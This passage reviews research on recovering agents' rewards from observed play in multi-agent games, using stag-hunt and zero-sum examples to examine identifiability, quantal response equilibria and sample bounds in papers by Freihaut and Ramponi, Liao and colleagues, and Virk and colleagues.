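An observer who sees both hunters choose stag learns two things. Hunter 1 earns at least as much from stag as from hare when hunter 2 chooses stag, and the same holds with the hunters swapped. The other four payoffs can be anything. Freihaut and Ramponi give two feasible alternatives to the original game:

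| Choices | Original payoffs | First alternative | Second alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag, Stag | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Stag, Hare | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| Hare, Stag | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Hare, Hare | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In the first alternative, hunting stag is better whatever the other hunter does, so (Hare, Hare) is no longer an equilibrium. In the second, (Stag, Hare) and (Hare, Stag) become equilibria.

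These cases are common. If all eight payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the two comparisons leave a quarter of all possible games, and (Hare, Hare) is an equilibrium in only a quarter of those. More recordings of (Stag, Stag) would not narrow the feasible set, because the first one already gives it exactly.

This ambiguity matters as soon as the other agent changes its action. If hunter 2 switches to hare, hunter 1 should switch to hare too in the original game but stay with stag in both alternatives. The commuter who always takes the bridge leaves a similar ambiguity about the tunnel and the ferry, but it matters only if the bridge closes.

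Freihaut and Ramponi consider requiring a feasible reward to preserve every equilibrium of the original game. If the observer also knew that (Hare, Hare) was an equilibrium, this requirement would rule out both alternatives. But the observer would need to know equilibria that the agents never played, and computing even one equilibrium is intractable in general. The zero reward would also remain feasible.

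The estimated rewards can still be useful in practice despite the ambiguity. In the paper's experiment, two agents cross a three-by-three grid, and a selection rule picks one reward from the estimated set. Copying the agents works better at first in the original grid. After the researchers add an obstacle, the copied policy never gets agent 1 to its goal, while the recovered reward still leads to a small Nash gap once there are enough samples.

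### Agents who randomise

The alternative that Freihaut and Ramponi develop is to assume that agents earn an entropy bonus, like the softmax expert. If two agents have policies μ and ν, the first plays

μ(a | s) ∝ exp(Σ ν(b | s) Q(s, a, b) / λ), summed over b,

and the second responds to μ in the same way. A pair of policies that satisfies both conditions is a quantal response equilibrium.

The paper treats this equilibrium as unique, but that isn't always true. In the stag hunt, if the other hunter chooses stag with probability p, stag earns 3p and hare earns 1 − p, so in equilibrium

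p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(4p − 1)/λ)).

At λ = 1 the only solution is about 0.94. At λ = 0.25 there are three, at about 0.03, 0.13 and almost 1, so the hunters may nearly always choose hare or nearly always choose stag. The equilibrium is unique for every positive λ in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, and for large enough λ in other games.

The observer learns more mainly because the agents randomise. Each hunter now meets both actions of the other, so its behaviour reflects its payoffs for all four joint actions. In the paper's example, the hunters have the original payoffs and known temperatures of 2 and 1, and choose stag with probabilities 0.78 and 0.89. (The paper lists the temperatures as 0.5 and 1, which fits its numbers only if they are inverse temperatures.) Let x be the advantage of stag over hare when the other hunter chooses stag, and y the advantage of hare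 over stag when the other chooses hare. If both hunters have the same x and y, then

0.89x − 0.11y = 2 ln(0.78/0.22) = 2.53

0.78x − 0.22y = ln(0.89/0.11) = 2.09

The solution is approximately x = 3 and y = 1, which rules out both alternatives in the table. The payoffs themselves remain unknown because only the differences between them affect behaviour.

This result depends on the symmetry and on the different temperatures. If the temperatures were equal, the hunters could behave identically, and the two equations would coincide. Without symmetry, there would be two equations for four unknowns. The estimate of y is also sensitive to small errors, because the hunters rarely face a partner who chooses hare. If the observer estimates 0.88 instead of 0.89, a typical error after about 1,000 rounds, the estimate of y is 2.2 instead of 1.

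In general, the formula for softmax experts determines only an average of each agent's reward over the other agent's actions:

Σ ν(b | s) R(s, a, b) = λ log μ(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ ν(b | s) p(s′ | s, a, b) V(s′)

The left sum is over b, and the right sum is over b and s′. In a zero-sum game with 20 states and five actions per player, the reward has 500 entries, but the two policies provide only 160 independent numbers, so at least 340 numbers remain free.

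Freihaut and Ramponi also examine zero-sum rewards that split into one part for each player's action. They conclude that a single equilibrium then determines the reward up to a constant. This conclusion holds in a one-step game, but their argument treats the value function as known. If only one player's actions affect the next state, potential shaping changes that player's part of the reward without changing either policy, so the reward remains ambiguous, as in the single-agent case.

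Their sample bound for randomising agents has an extra factor of 1/Δ⁴, where Δ is the smallest probability with which either agent plays any action. This factor is 160,000 when Δ = 0.05. The proof isn't valid as written, because it upper-bounds a quantity that is always at least 1 by a term that shrinks to zero as the amount of data grows.

Much of the factor is also avoidable. To match a true reward, the proof puts the whole correction on one joint action. If the other agent plays its part of that action only 5% of the time, the correction must be 20 times as large. Adding the same correction for every action of the other agent corrects the average without this enlargement. The usual difficulty of estimating the logarithm of a small probability remains.

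### Zero-sum games with a known temperature

*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) obtains stronger results for two-player zero-sum games. Equilibrium selection causes the least trouble in these games, even without regularisation, because all Nash equilibria give a player the same value. The paper assumes that λ is known and that the payoff is a weighted sum of d known features. Comparing each action with a reference action then gives A₁ + A₂ − 2 linear equations for the weights. The weights are unique exactly when the matrix of these equations has rank d, which requires d to be at most A₁ + A₂ − 2. Without the feature assumption, the payoff table has A₁A₂ unknowns, which is always more than the number of equations, so the equations cannot determine it uniquely.

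Whether the rank is sufficient also depends on how the players behave. Suppose player 1 wins θ₁ if both choose action 1, θ₂ if both choose action 2, and nothing otherwise. If λ = 1 and the players choose action 1 with probabilities μ and ν, the equations are

νθ₁ − (1 − ν)θ₂ = ln[μ/(1 − μ)]

(1 − μ)θ₂ − μθ₁ = ln[ν/(1 − ν)]

The equilibrium equations have a unique solution for the stakes θ₁ and θ₂ unless the players' action probabilities, μ and ν, are equal. With θ₁ = 2 and θ₂ = 1, the probabilities are about 0.52 and 0.36, so the observer can recover both stakes. But if the stakes are equal, both players choose each action half the time whether the stakes are 1 or 1,000, so the observer can't recover their size.

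In the second case, as with state-only rewards, a tiny estimation error abruptly changes the estimated feasible set. Suppose both stakes are 1 and 10,000 rounds give frequencies of 0.505 and 0.495, whose errors are typical in size. The equations then have the unique solution θ₁ = 0.02 and θ₂ = −0.02, although the true feasible set is the whole line θ₁ = θ₂.

Liao and colleagues prevent this by accepting all weights for which the sum of squared errors in the equations is at most a threshold κ, subject to a limit on the size of the weights. If κ shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observed rounds, this confidence set contains every feasible weight vector with high probability. Its Hausdorff distance from the feasible set is of order

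√((A₁² + A₂² + (A₁ + A₂) log(1/δ)) / n).

The experiments use κ = 1,000/n, which is 0.1 in the example. The true stakes (1, 1) have a squared error of 0.001, so they stay in the set, but the set also contains stakes that differ from each other by almost 0.5. The theoretical value of κ depends on the smallest probability in each player's policy, which the observer doesn't know.

For Markov games over H steps, the equations apply to the Q-function in each state, and subtracting the estimated value of the next state then gives the reward. The reward at a given step is unique only if the rank condition holds at that step and all later ones. The Hausdorff distance again shrinks like one over the square root of the number of episodes, provided the players visit every state at every step with at least some fixed probability. A second version drops this requirement by assuming that the policies also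 depend on known features, and it measures the average error over visited states.

In simulated one-step games with unique weights, the errors shrink at about the predicted rate. When the weights aren't unique, the estimated payoffs don't converge to the true ones, but the predicted equilibrium still converges to the true equilibrium. The Markov game experiment has four states, five actions per player and six steps. Increasing the sample size from 10,000 to 100,000 reduces the error in predicted behaviour from 0.0071 to 0.0024, close to the expected factor of √10. The reward error falls only from 2.46 to 1.44, whereas a factor of √10 would have brought it to 0.78.

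### When the temperature is unknown

Behaviour depends only on the ratio of the payoffs to λ, so careful players with low stakes look the same as careless players with high stakes. In the example above, stakes of 2 and 1 at λ = 1 lead to the same play as stakes of 4 and 2 at λ = 2. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) resolves this by assuming that the weight vector has a known length, such as 1. The weights and λ are then unique exactly when the rank condition holds and the players don't choose all actions equally often.

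The method uses least squares to solve the equations for the weights divided by λ, then picks the λ that gives the weights the assumed length. The errors in λ and the weights both shrink like 1/√n. If the assumed length is wrong, λ and the weights are wrong by the same factor, but the relative importance of the features is unaffected.

In a test with ten actions per player, five features, 10,000 samples and a true λ of 2, the new method's average error in the weights was 0.124. A method that knew λ had an error of 0.140, and assuming λ = 1 or λ = 4 raised the error to 0.503 or 1.045, respectively. The true weights have length 1, so halving or doubling them would by itself cause an error of 0.5 or 1. The new method's advantage over the method that knew λ is less impressive than it looks, because the new method was given the correct length of the weights instead.

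Virk and colleagues also assume a zero-sum game, known features and a single λ for both players. Their theorem for Markov games requires a known transition model, although in simulations with eight states, estimating the model from the same data hardly increased the error. When the rank condition fails, they construct a confidence set that contains all feasible pairs of weights and λ with high probability, given an upper limit on λ. Unlike Liao and colleagues, they don't bound how much larger the confidence set can be than the feasible set.
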